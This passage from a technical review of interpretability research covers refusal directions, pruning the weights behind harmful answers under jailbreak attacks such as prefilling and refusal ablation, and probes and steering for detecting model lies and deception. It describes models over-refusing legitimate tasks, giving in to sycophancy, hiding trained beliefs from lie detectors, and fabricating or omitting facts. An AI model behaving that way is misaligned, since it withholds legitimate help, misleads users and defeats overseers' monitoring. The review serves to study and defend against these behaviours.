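A different training method can give each kind of refusal its own control. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers that began with a special marker, with one marker for ordinary replies and one for each of five kinds of refusal, such as safety and incomplete requests. They could then reduce one kind of refusal separately, without further training, by making its marker less likely when the model ran. Their five categories come from the same dataset as five of the sets that Joad and colleagues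 used, so the common control in ordinary chat models probably comes from how developers train them rather than from a requirement of the task.

### Correct and mistaken refusals

To reduce over-refusal, a developer needs an intervention that removes mistaken refusals and leaves correct ones in place, so a mechanism that controls both is a poor target. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this by giving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model legitimate tasks involving sensitive text, such as translating into French a question about how to make chlorine gas. The model often refused, even though translating the question doesn't answer it.

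Ablating the direction for harmful requests reduced the refusal rate from 55% to 25% on the legitimate tasks and from 65% to 20% on harmful requests, so it removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of only 0.41, but that overlap was enough for the ablation to affect both.

Mistaken refusals also differed from task to task. Their activations lay close to those for successful answers to the same task, and no single direction captured them all. Steering designed for each task did better than the general ablation, cutting the rate of mistaken refusals from 55% to zero, but it also cut the rate of correct refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 30%. The samples were small, and all 48 mistaken refusals in the main experiment came from translation and sentiment analysis.

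Despite its name, the XSTest direction in Joad and colleagues' study provides little evidence about mistaken refusals, because they seem to have computed it by comparing the benchmark's unsafe prompts with its safe ones, not by looking at safe prompts that the model refused. In a separate check, they compared harmless prompts that Gemma refused with harmless prompts it answered. The resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.1 to the main refusal direction in most samples, and 0.39 when they computed the main direction from XSTest. As in Maskey and colleagues' experiment, most of what distinguishes a mistaken refusal lies outside the main direction.

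The different kinds of refusal mainly share a control near the output, which several separate judgments about a request can trigger. An intervention on this control transfers across topics, languages and even reasons for refusing, but it affects refusals made for good and bad reasons alike. A steering vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction is therefore worth checking even when the vector is meant for something unrelated to safety. To make a model refuse harmful requests in Bashkir more often, or translate a sentence about chlorine gas, developers would do better to change how it assesses those requests than to adjust the shared control.

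## What different kinds of harmful response share

When an attack stops a model from refusing, the model still has to write the harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues wanted to know whether models use the same components to write every kind of harmful answer, and whether ordinary answers need those components too. They tested this mainly by pruning individual weights in three chat models: an 8-billion-parameter Llama and two Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

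### Choosing the weights

A refusal reveals little about how a model would have answered. So the researchers disabled refusal in a copy of each model, collected its answers to 412 harmful requests of many kinds, and scored every weight by its contribution to those answers:

harm score of a weight = weight × gradient of the loss on the harmful answer

For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 has a score of −0.01. Setting the weight to zero lowers it by 0.5, so the loss should rise by about 0.01 and the harmful answer should become less likely. If the gradient were +0.02, setting the weight to zero would make the harmful answer more likely.

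Pruning methods often ignore the sign of a weight's score because they look for weights that matter in either direction. The sign is essential here because the models became more harmful when Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights with the most positive scores.

The researchers averaged each weight's score over all the answers. A weight that helps produce malware but hinders hate speech would have an average near zero, so this procedure favors weights that help with most kinds of harm. To find out whether different kinds of harm share weights, we need the experiments that select weights using one kind at a time.

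They also scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, since they wanted to protect any weight with a large influence on ordinary answers. They then pruned the difference between the two lists:

pruned weights = weights with the most negative harm scores − weights with the largest benign scores

The protected list was at least ten times as long as the list of candidates. About 0.0005% of the parameters remained, or roughly 40,000 in the Llama model. In a February talk about the project, Orgad (2026) said that 100 or fewer remained in a typical matrix of about 16 million entries.

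### How far harmful output falls

The main test used 150 new requests about adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to answers with specific, usable information. Because chat models refuse most such requests, the researchers also attacked the models using prefilling, refusal ablation, fine-tuning, obfuscated text, optimized suffixes, translation and many-shot prompts.

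The strongest results come from searching over many pruning settings and testing them on requests from the same dataset that supplied the pruning examples. Under refusal ablation combined with prefilling, the best settings reduced the harm score by 82% in Llama and by 95% and 91% in the two Qwen models, and lowered accuracy on trivia questions by at most five points.

The same combination of attacks was more successful on the new requests. The pruned Llama model scored 0.35, down from 0.67 before pruning, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46 after pruning. The smaller Qwen model did much better, at 0.13. So the best results depend partly on choosing the best setting and testing it on familiar kinds of request.

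Results for the other attacks also varied. Pruning cut the harm score by more than 99% in all three models when the researchers combined translation with a jailbreak prompt. For the longest many-shot prompts, it cut the score by 93% and 95% in the Qwen models but by only 44% in Llama. At one intermediate length, the pruned Llama model had a slightly higher harm score than the original.

A low score doesn't mean that the model responds sensibly. Pruned models sometimes refused, fell into a loop, or repeated a single letter. Orgad said that the smaller Qwen model answered harmful requests only with gibberish but remained coherent on everything else.

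Ordinary abilities declined slightly. Trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the smaller Qwen model. Average accuracy on a set of reasoning and language benchmarks fell by five points in Llama and four in Qwen.

Two controls tested whether the choice of weights mattered. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect on harmful output or ordinary abilities. This is a weak control, since most weights in a large model do very little. A better control was to prune the weights ranked just below the chosen ones. This also reduced harmful output, but by less than pruning the chosen ones did, and the difference was largest under the strongest attacks. In Llama, it did more damage to ordinary abilities, especially following instructions.

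The highest-ranked weights are therefore the best targets, but harmful answers also depend on lower-ranked weights. The full set behind harmful answers must be larger than the 0.0005% of weights that gave a good trade-off when pruned.

### From one kind of harm to another

To test transfer, Orgad and colleagues pruned weights selected using one category of harm and measured the effect on another. Many requests belong to two categories. For example, malware that steals personal data also violates privacy. The researchers removed such requests from the pruning data and checked the test requests by hand, which left some pairs of categories with too few examples to test.

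Harmful output fell substantially in every tested pair in all three models. Pruning Llama with malware examples also reduced adult content, hate speech and instructions for physical harm. In every model, as in the one described earlier, weights chosen for different harms overlapped more with each other than with weights chosen for trivia questions.

The behavioral result is more convincing than the overlap result, because the protection step probably accounts for some of the gap in overlap. Trivia is also a poor match for harmful requests, because trivia answers are usually a few words long, while harmful answers are often guides with numbered steps. Harmless guides in the same format would be a better comparison. The format probably can't explain the whole result, though, since ordinary instructions also call for long answers, and the protection step should have spared most weights that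 help write them.

The shared weights also affect some harmless answers. Orgad and colleagues asked the models for ordinary financial advice, a subject close to requests they learn to refuse, such as how to trade on inside information. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models still answered most questions, but the smaller one began with an apology 73% of the time and the larger one 46% of the time. Neither had done so before.

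General benchmarks would almost entirely miss this side effect. The effect suggests that the weights respond to subjects that models learn to treat as risky, whether or not a request is harmful. Harmful behaviors also share these weights only to a limited extent, since pruning the weights only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, which a later section covers.

### Why factual knowledge was a useful control

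For any chosen ability, a search through billions of weights might find a small set that can be changed to disable that ability without affecting the others. If so, the ease of removing harmful answers would reflect the power of the search, and we would learn little from it about how models produce harm.

Orgad and colleagues checked this by applying the same procedure to factual knowledge. They selected weights using the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions, protected the weights needed for ordinary instructions, and pruned by varying amounts. In all three models, trivia accuracy and harmful output fell together in a roughly linear relationship. So the method can't cleanly remove every ability, and something other than the method must explain why harmful answers are separable.

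This comparison is asymmetrical. A useful harmful answer contains facts, and the classifier gives higher scores to answers with specific information. A model that has lost many facts should therefore score lower for harm even if it has separate machinery for harmful answers. But a model can recall the capital of France without being able to write malware.

Trivia also covers many subjects, and there is no obvious reason for one small set of weights to support them all. A narrower ability, such as writing recipes or legal disclaimers, would be a harder test. If researchers could remove the ability to write recipes as cleanly as the ability to write harmful answers, harmful answers would be one of many kinds of writing that depend on a few specialized weights. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may be separable too.

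### Producing, refusing, detecting and explaining

A model can respond to a harmful request by answering it, refusing, judging whether it is harmful, or explaining why. Orgad and colleagues selected weights for each of these abilities in turn and measured what happened to the others. They used prefilling where refusals would otherwise have hidden an ability. The table shows the results for Llama and the smaller Qwen model.

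| Model and ability pruned | Harm score (0–1) | Refusal rate | Harmful requests judged harmful | Harmless requests judged harmful | Quality of explanations (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 0.55 | 85% | 99% | 2% | 4.6 |
| Llama, producing | 0.04 | 99% | 100% | 32% | 4.2 |
| Llama, refusing | 0.78 | 11% | 99% | 63% | 3.8 |
| Llama, explaining | 0.03 | 23% | 17% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Qwen, none | 0.17 | 100% | 99% | 0% | 5.0 |
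| Qwen, producing | 0.00 | 100% | 90% | 8% | 3.9 |
| Qwen, refusing | 0.64 | 19% | 18% | 12% | 2.4 |
| Qwen, explaining | 0.51 | 98% | 99% | 0% | 3.7 |
| Qwen, detecting | 0.07 | 81% | 0% | 0% | 4.5 |

Pruning the weights for producing harmful answers nearly eliminated those answers, yet both models still recognized at least 90% of harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues call the damage to detection and explanation minimal, which seems to understate it. Llama judged 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%, and the quality of Qwen's explanations fell from a perfect 5.0 to 3.9. Without prefilling, both models refused almost every request for an explanation. The models kept most of their understanding of harm, but a developer who wanted a content moderator would face many false alarms and refusals to discuss harm.

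Pruning a model's ability to produce harmful responses leaves its ability to refuse harmful requests in place, and the reverse is also true. This double dissociation is weaker evidence than the one between reasoning and fluency in patients with brain damage, because refusing and complying are opposites, so anything that makes a model refuse less will tend to make it comply more. But the models pruned for harmful answers did badly even when the researchers bypassed refusal, so the pruning damaged more than the choice between refusing and complying.

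Refusing harmful requests seems to share more with understanding harm than producing harmful answers does. After losing its refusal weights, Qwen recognized only 18% of harmful requests and gave strange explanations, such as objecting to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" was ambiguous and might mean software for pirate-themed games. This method prunes about 2,600 times as many weights as the one for harmful answers, so some of the damage may come from the number of weights removed. However, a second method that pruned far fewer weights also lowered the explanation scores, to 3.0 in Llama and 3.7 in Qwen.

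The sets of weights for the four abilities overlapped by less than 3.3%, yet pruning one set often affected the other abilities. When Orgad and colleagues pruned Llama's explanation weights, its harm score fell from 0.55 to 0.03 and its answers about harm became mostly incoherent, although its trivia accuracy barely changed. In Qwen, pruning the explanation weights raised the harm score to 0.51. Two random sets of this size would be expected to overlap by only about 0.0003%, so even a 3% overlap would be thousands of times higher than chance.

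The ability to detect harm was the hardest to isolate. In Llama, no tested setting impaired it without also destroying trivia accuracy and coherence. In Qwen, pruning seemed to isolate it, but the pruned model answered "no" to every request, harmful or harmless, so it may have lost the tendency to say "yes" rather than the ability to recognize harm.

At Orgad's talk, a listener suggested that Llama and Qwen might differ because the companies trained them differently, or because the method gives inconsistent results. Repeating the analysis on several sizes of each model would help to decide, because models from the same family should give similar results if training is the cause. Orgad agreed, and said that the experiments had been too expensive to extend to the larger Qwen model.

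### How separability grows during training

Orgad and colleagues suspected that safety training makes harmful answers separable. They tested this on OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. The first three stages teach the model to predict text, and the third uses longer documents. The next three are supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning from rewards for the model's own answers.

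The table gives the largest reduction in harmful output that the researchers achieved without lowering trivia accuracy by more than ten points. All the results are from prefilling attacks. The last column adds refusal ablation, which they applied only to versions trained to follow instructions.

| Stage | Answers with refusal-like wording, before and after pruning | Reduction in harm | Reduction in harm with refusal ablated |
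|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 33% → 8% | 47% | – |
| Mid-training | 45% → 13% | 55% | – |
| Long documents | 50% → 50% | 78% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46% → 96% | 82% | 39% |
| Preference optimization | 79% → 99% | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 87% → 98% | 99% | 96% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning works mostly by making the model refuse, and more than half of the benefit disappears once the researchers ablate refusal. After preference optimization, pruning impairs harmful answers even when refusal is ablated. A ten-point drop in trivia accuracy is large for a model that answers fewer than half of the questions correctly, but the gap between stages remains when the limit is five points, with reductions of 39%, 83% and 73% for the last three stages.

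Other models mostly fit this account. The chat version of Llama is more separable than the version before safety training, with a reduction under prefilling of 95% compared with 57%. A Mistral chat model without explicit safety training resembles OLMo after supervised fine-tuning, because its reduction falls from 90% to 40% when the researchers ablate refusal. The Qwen models were already highly separable before chat training, but they also already refused harmful requests, probably because their original training data included examples of refusal.

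These results don't establish that preference optimization is the cause. The later versions of OLMo have also had more training of every kind, and mid-training included safety examples without making harmful answers much more separable. A proper test would run preference optimization on the same version of the model with and without safety examples.

Orgad and colleagues think separability shows that training reorganizes the model and compresses the machinery for harmful answers into fewer weights. Training may instead leave the machinery where it was but make harmful answers easier to disrupt, so that removing a few weights is enough to stop them. With refusal ablated and nothing pruned, OLMo gives about equally harmful answers after each of the last three training stages, so harmful answers are not obviously weaker after preference optimization. But the classifier scores only the finished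 text and could miss a fall in how strongly the model favors a harmful answer over other replies.

An older result suggests that safety training isn't always necessary. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) reduced toxic text from GPT-2, which had no safety training, by ablating 12 of the 11,600 connections between its components. The two results don't directly conflict, because each connection carries much more information than a single weight, and writing toxic text is easier than giving useful instructions for causing harm.

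Harmful answers were easier to separate from ordinary abilities in larger Qwen chat models. Orgad and colleagues couldn't separate them in the smallest model they tested, which had 1.5 billion parameters. They could with 7 billion parameters, but with considerable side effects, and the models with 14 and 32 billion were the most separable. If this trend continues, pruning could be more selective in still larger models.

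### A harm module or a switch

The pruned weights might form a module that performs most of the computation for composing harmful answers, or they might act as a switch that lets harmful requests reach the circuitry the model uses for everything else.

These weights are very unlikely to form a self-sufficient module. They are necessary for harmful answers, but a model that keeps only them collapses, and 40,000 numbers can't hold everything needed to write a malware tutorial.

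Fine-tuning on only 30 harmful examples restored much of the harm score, and this fast recovery also favors a switch. However, the recovery was incomplete. A second language model rated how useful the answers would be to a malicious user. The typical answer from an unpruned model scored 9 out of 10, while many more answers from the pruned models scored between 1 and 4. When asked to design a tool for writing fake reviews, the pruned Llama model gave a name and a one-line description, while the original model listed the tool's features.

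Even harmless fine-tuning partly reversed the effect of pruning. After training on ordinary instructions, the larger Qwen model's score on direct requests rose from about 0.01 to 0.15, not far below the 0.22 of an unpruned model with the same training. The pruned Llama model scored only 0.04. In the linear example, recovery through ordinary training indicated that an intervention had changed something general-purpose. Here, recovery could also occur because the new training weakens refusal and exposes any ability to produce harm that remained after pruning.

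Orgad and colleagues looked for a short run of consecutive layers in which pruning would work as well as pruning the whole model. For refusal, they found a run of five to seven layers in every model. For harmful answers, they needed half of Llama's layers, and in the Qwen models no run covering half the layers was enough. The comparison is uneven because the refusal method removes far more weights. The weights it removes from a few layers probably outnumber the entire set removed for harmful answers by hundreds of times. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that pruning cuts the path to a harmful answer at a single point.

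The small share of weights, 0.0005%, is also less meaningful than it seems, because it depends on the choice of axes for the model's activations. In the published chat log from the talk, hosted by the Bau Lab (2026), a listener asked whether the results would survive a change of basis, meaning a different choice of axes. The axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. We could rotate them and adjust the weights to match without changing any of the model's answers, but a contribution that now sits in one weight might then spread over thousands. The change in behavior after pruning is real whichever axes we use.

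Harmful answers most plausibly depend on many small connections, spread through the layers, that ordinary answers depend on much less. These connections are close to what this report calls a behavior-wide component, and they are among the best evidence that such components exist. The side effects on financial advice show that the connections are not used only for harm. No other group appears to have repeated the experiments yet, and a study of fine-tuning, covered in a later section, reached a more skeptical conclusion about whether safety has a distinct location in a model.

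## What different kinds of dishonesty share

A reader can usually tell from the text of an answer whether it is harmful, but not whether it is dishonest. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may be mistaken, lying, or playing a character who is bad at geography. To tell these apart, researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property such as truthfulness from a model's activations. A linear probe scores each activation by how far it lies along one direction, and researchers can also use that direction to steer the model.

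If every kind of dishonesty shared one such direction, a single probe could detect them all, and steering along it might make a model more honest in general.

### Falsehood, lying and intent

A model can represent a statement as false without asserting it, for example when a user asks it to check a claim. It lies when it asserts something it represents as false. Deceiving someone intentionally means trying to give them a false belief. A model can do this without lying if it leaves out an important fact.

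*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, whatever the model's intention. By this definition, a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The training may instead have changed its belief, or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex.

Intent is the hardest of the three to establish. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) uses a probe on an AI agent's activations to predict, before the agent decides, whether it will deceive. But the labels record only what the agent went on to do, so the probe could be detecting anything that tends to precede deceptive behavior.

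### One truth direction or many

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent the truth of simple statements along a single direction, which carried over between topics and sentence structures. Other researchers found that probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" failed on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained this failure with two directions, one that tracks truth whether or not a statement is negated, and one that reverses for negated statements.

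Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes on seven sets of questions, on subjects including trivia, biology and mathematics. The probes transferred between similar sets but usually did much worse on dissimilar ones, and most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found even lower similarities in five models, with no pair of tasks above 0.31.

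These results conflict less than they seem to, because the probes were trained on different labels. Marks and Tegmark's probes predicted whether statements supplied by the researchers were true, whereas Azizian's predicted whether the model's own answer was correct. A model can sincerely give a wrong answer, so a probe for correctness may detect something like confidence, which could well take different forms in biology and arithmetic.

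The choice of layer and task also matters, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on simple facts was nearly perfect on them from the fourth layer, but scored close to 0 on negated facts until about the tenth. By the middle layers it did well on both. Bürger's pair of directions may therefore describe a stage in the model's processing rather than its final representation of truth.

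Probes also transferred poorly when a statement took several steps to check. A probe trained to judge how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was present, but in a form the first probe couldn't detect.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specific truth directions coexist. They tested this mainly on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using five kinds of truth:

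- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether an action, such as giving a jury correct information, is wrong)

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again as a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements. The user then expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as a lie.

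Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth or lie it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, and on some earlier tests in which a model lies to achieve a goal. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying.

The sycophancy result may partly reflect how the researchers defined a lie. A model that defers to a self-described physics professor might no longer represent its first answer as correct. The Llama model changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and did so more often when it had been less confident. The results were similar when the researchers used only cases in which it had started out confident. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the model's confidence before hearing from the professor doesn't show what it represents afterwards.

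A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as that domain's own probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one domain fails to find them. However, the joint probe had seen examples of every kind of lie in the test, so it could have done well without finding a general direction. If two kinds of lie had unrelated directions, a and b, a probe along a + b could detect both. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of their tasks and tested it on the seventh, performance fell substantially. Joint training therefore works well for known kinds of lie, but it gives much less assurance about new ones.

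### Measuring the similarity of probes

Ordinary cosine similarity treats every dimension of the activations alike. The Llama model has 8,192 dimensions, but activations in this experiment varied mainly along fewer than 200 of them. A probe's direction can contain a lot of noise in the remaining dimensions without any effect on its scores, and this noise can hide a real similarity between two probes. Ying and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which gives more weight to directions along which the data vary:

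similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A) × (w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which contains the variance of each dimension and the covariance of each pair. Suppose there are only two dimensions, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes point along (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because the probes agree on the dimension that varies most.

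Across pairs of domains, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is partly expected, because the measure is nearly a measure of transfer itself. It is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Probe B is almost perfect on its own domain, so its scores closely follow the true labels. When the similarity is high, probe A's scores follow the labels too.

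The measure also requires a probe for the new domain, and training one takes labeled examples from that domain. Anyone who has those examples can test the old probe on them directly. The measure is mainly useful as a warning that a low ordinary cosine doesn't prove that two probes detect different things.

### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

Ying and colleagues looked for directions that varied in how many domains they worked on. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction was at least 85% accurate on every domain, and the next four also did well across domains. After removing these and some directions shared by smaller groups of domains, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of these worked well on their own domain and performed near chance on the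 others.

In another experiment, they erased everything that a linear probe could use to recognize one kind of truth, such as fictional truth, then trained new probes for the other kinds. Each new probe still recognized its own kind perfectly without the erased directions. But some stopped transferring to certain kinds of truth while still transferring to others.

This uneven loss suggests that some directions serve several kinds of truth but not all. Ying and colleagues fitted a simple model of shared directions to their results, and in that fit the most capacity went to directions shared by three to six domains. A component could therefore be behavior-wide for one group of truth types and irrelevant to the rest.

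Chat training can change these groupings. Probes for four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in two Llama models before chat training, and 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The Qwen models showed a similar shift only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the two changes could also be independent effects of the same training.

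### What lie detectors detect

A common way to build a lie detector is to tell a model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, give it the same fact in both cases, and train a probe to recognize which instruction the model received. Researchers ignore the last few words of the fact, leaving something like "The blue whale is the", so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true.

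Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026) conclude that such probes capture an intention to deceive. That seems too strong, because the probes might equally capture the role the model was told to play. In their main experiments, on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance and the topic of the facts only 2.5%.

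Across ten tests of deception, probes trained with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.69. The best all-round instructions raised this to 0.72, and choosing the best instructions for each test raised it to 0.80, though that last figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose them after seeing the test results. But probes trained on examples from each test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations nearly always distinguish honest from deceptive answers, and most of the difficulty is in finding a probe that generalizes across tests.

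A probe can also fail because its training data don't determine what it should measure. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Jayabahu shows this with a game where a model learns to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one. If it tracks the answer the game calls for, it will seem to get the truth backwards with rivals, where the two are opposites.

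That happened in a Gemma model trained to play the game. The probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, but a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The truth was therefore still available, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, and because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have read a stored copy of it.

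Role-play raises the same problem in a more realistic form. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model would say in its usual role as an assistant, regardless of what the character believed.

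Most existing probes seemed to do well at first, but each true answer followed the assistant's prompt and each false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. To rule this out, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built a test in which the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the right one breaks it. For example, if the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the wrong answer might be "[11]" and the right one "(13)". The table gives the AUROC of five probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

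| What the probe learned from | Answers after their own prompts | Both answers after the character's prompt | Wrong answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
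| Facts, plus questions with orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first four probes come from earlier work, and their scores in the last column suggest they largely track whether the model is following instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the fifth to avoid this, so its perfect score in that column is unsurprising. Its score on role-play is more informative because its training data contained no role-play characters. There may be other confounders, though. In a Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the test in the last column and two similar ones but scored only 0.17 on role-play.

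If a probe's output changes with the character a model is playing, whether the probe has failed depends on its purpose. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a model playing both sides of an argument about whether it is conscious. Its internal representation of which claims were factual flipped back and forth as it changed roles. A probe that flips too may be measuring the current representation correctly, but it won't flag the character's false medical advice for a user who takes it seriously.

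Lies that come from training are harder still to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief that the user is female. A model with that belief used feminine word forms for the user when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies. On the trained models, their accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

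A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning did better, at 0.82. But the researchers had selected training examples whose reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this detector an advantage. The "Did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 when a prompt rather than training produced the gender-hiding behavior, so fine-tuning probably changed the signal this probe relied on.

### Reading a signal and steering a cause

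Like activity in a brain scan, the signal that a probe reads may be a consequence of the decision to lie instead of its cause. To find out whether truth directions matter to the model, Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it considered 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the model's preference between them:

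change = (log P(correct) − log P(wrong)) with steering − the same difference without steering

Steering with directions specific to one domain improved the model's preference for the correct answer by an average of 0.05, while the general direction worsened it by 0.07. These effects are small, changing the ratio of the correct and wrong answers' probabilities by about 5% and 7%. They were largest when the model already strongly favored the correct answer and minimal when it favored the wrong one, so steering mostly adjusted the model's confidence without correcting its mistakes.

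Ying and colleagues caution that the test favors the specific directions, most of which came from factual data. The general direction mixes information about facts with information about sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The experiment also measured factual accuracy, not lying. A fairer test of the general direction would be to steer the model along it while a user presses the model to change its answer, and count how often the model gives in.

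Other studies of factual errors found a similar gap between reading and steering. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a model about real and invented things. One direction separated the two perfectly, but steering along it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. A direction the researchers chose by hand reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40% without causing refusals on questions about real things. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along the directions of its hallucination probes corrected none of the errors. That is weak evidence about lying, because a model that hallucinates may not know the right answer, in which case steering could not bring it out.

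Deception provides a better test because the model does have the correct answer. In *Rift* (2026), Nyoma steered a small Qwen model along a direction that separated lies from honest answers. Adding the direction turned all eight honest answers false by a loose standard, but the outputs were incoherent and none contained a plausible lie. Subtracting it never restored the truth. The experiment used only eight facts and one very small model, so this could easily be a failure of the particular method. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that steering along a truth direction made models more truthful, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) notes.

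The best evidence for a shared cause comes from Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. He tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in two settings, one where it was ordered to deceive and one where it only had an incentive to. In each setting, the model could fabricate a claim or omit an important fact. The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. The table shows how deceptive another language model rated the answers, from 0 to 100, before and after Luikham subtracted a direction.

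| Behavior | No steering | Subtracting the instructed direction | Subtracting the spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

Steering transferred well between instructed and spontaneous dishonesty. The instructed direction reduced spontaneous omission about 90% as much as the spontaneous direction did. The spontaneous direction reduced both instructed fabrication and instructed omission a little over 60% as much as the instructed direction did. Some of this effect may come from disturbing the model at all, because random directions turned 35% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 97% for the instructed direction and 86% for the spontaneous direction.

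Although instructed deception gave better steering directions than spontaneous deception, it gave worse probes. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception, while the best probes trained on instructed deception were 89% accurate on spontaneous deception.

The best place to detect deception also differed from the best place to steer it. Steering worked best with directions computed at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began, but probes at that token could barely detect spontaneous deception, with 53% accuracy. The probes used a later layer than the steering did, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a cause of deception can be hard to detect even when it is fairly easy to manipulate.

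*Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, argues that a probe can still be useful for detection when steering with it fails, but that the failure weakens any claim that the probe has found the mechanism. Conversely, a direction that changes deception in two settings, as in Luikham's result, may be a poor monitor in either. A developer who wants to make a model more honest can reasonably try steering along directions from a probe that works on many kinds of lie, but has to test separately whether this reduces each kind.

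## Side effects of steering

A developer who steers a model to be more honest also needs to know what else will change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects across 67 behaviors, including thoroughness, empathy and strictness in refusing. They tested two Gemma models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion.

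### The cross-effect matrix

For each behavior, Ong and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts, then steered the model along it:

new activation = old activation + α × typical length of an activation × direction

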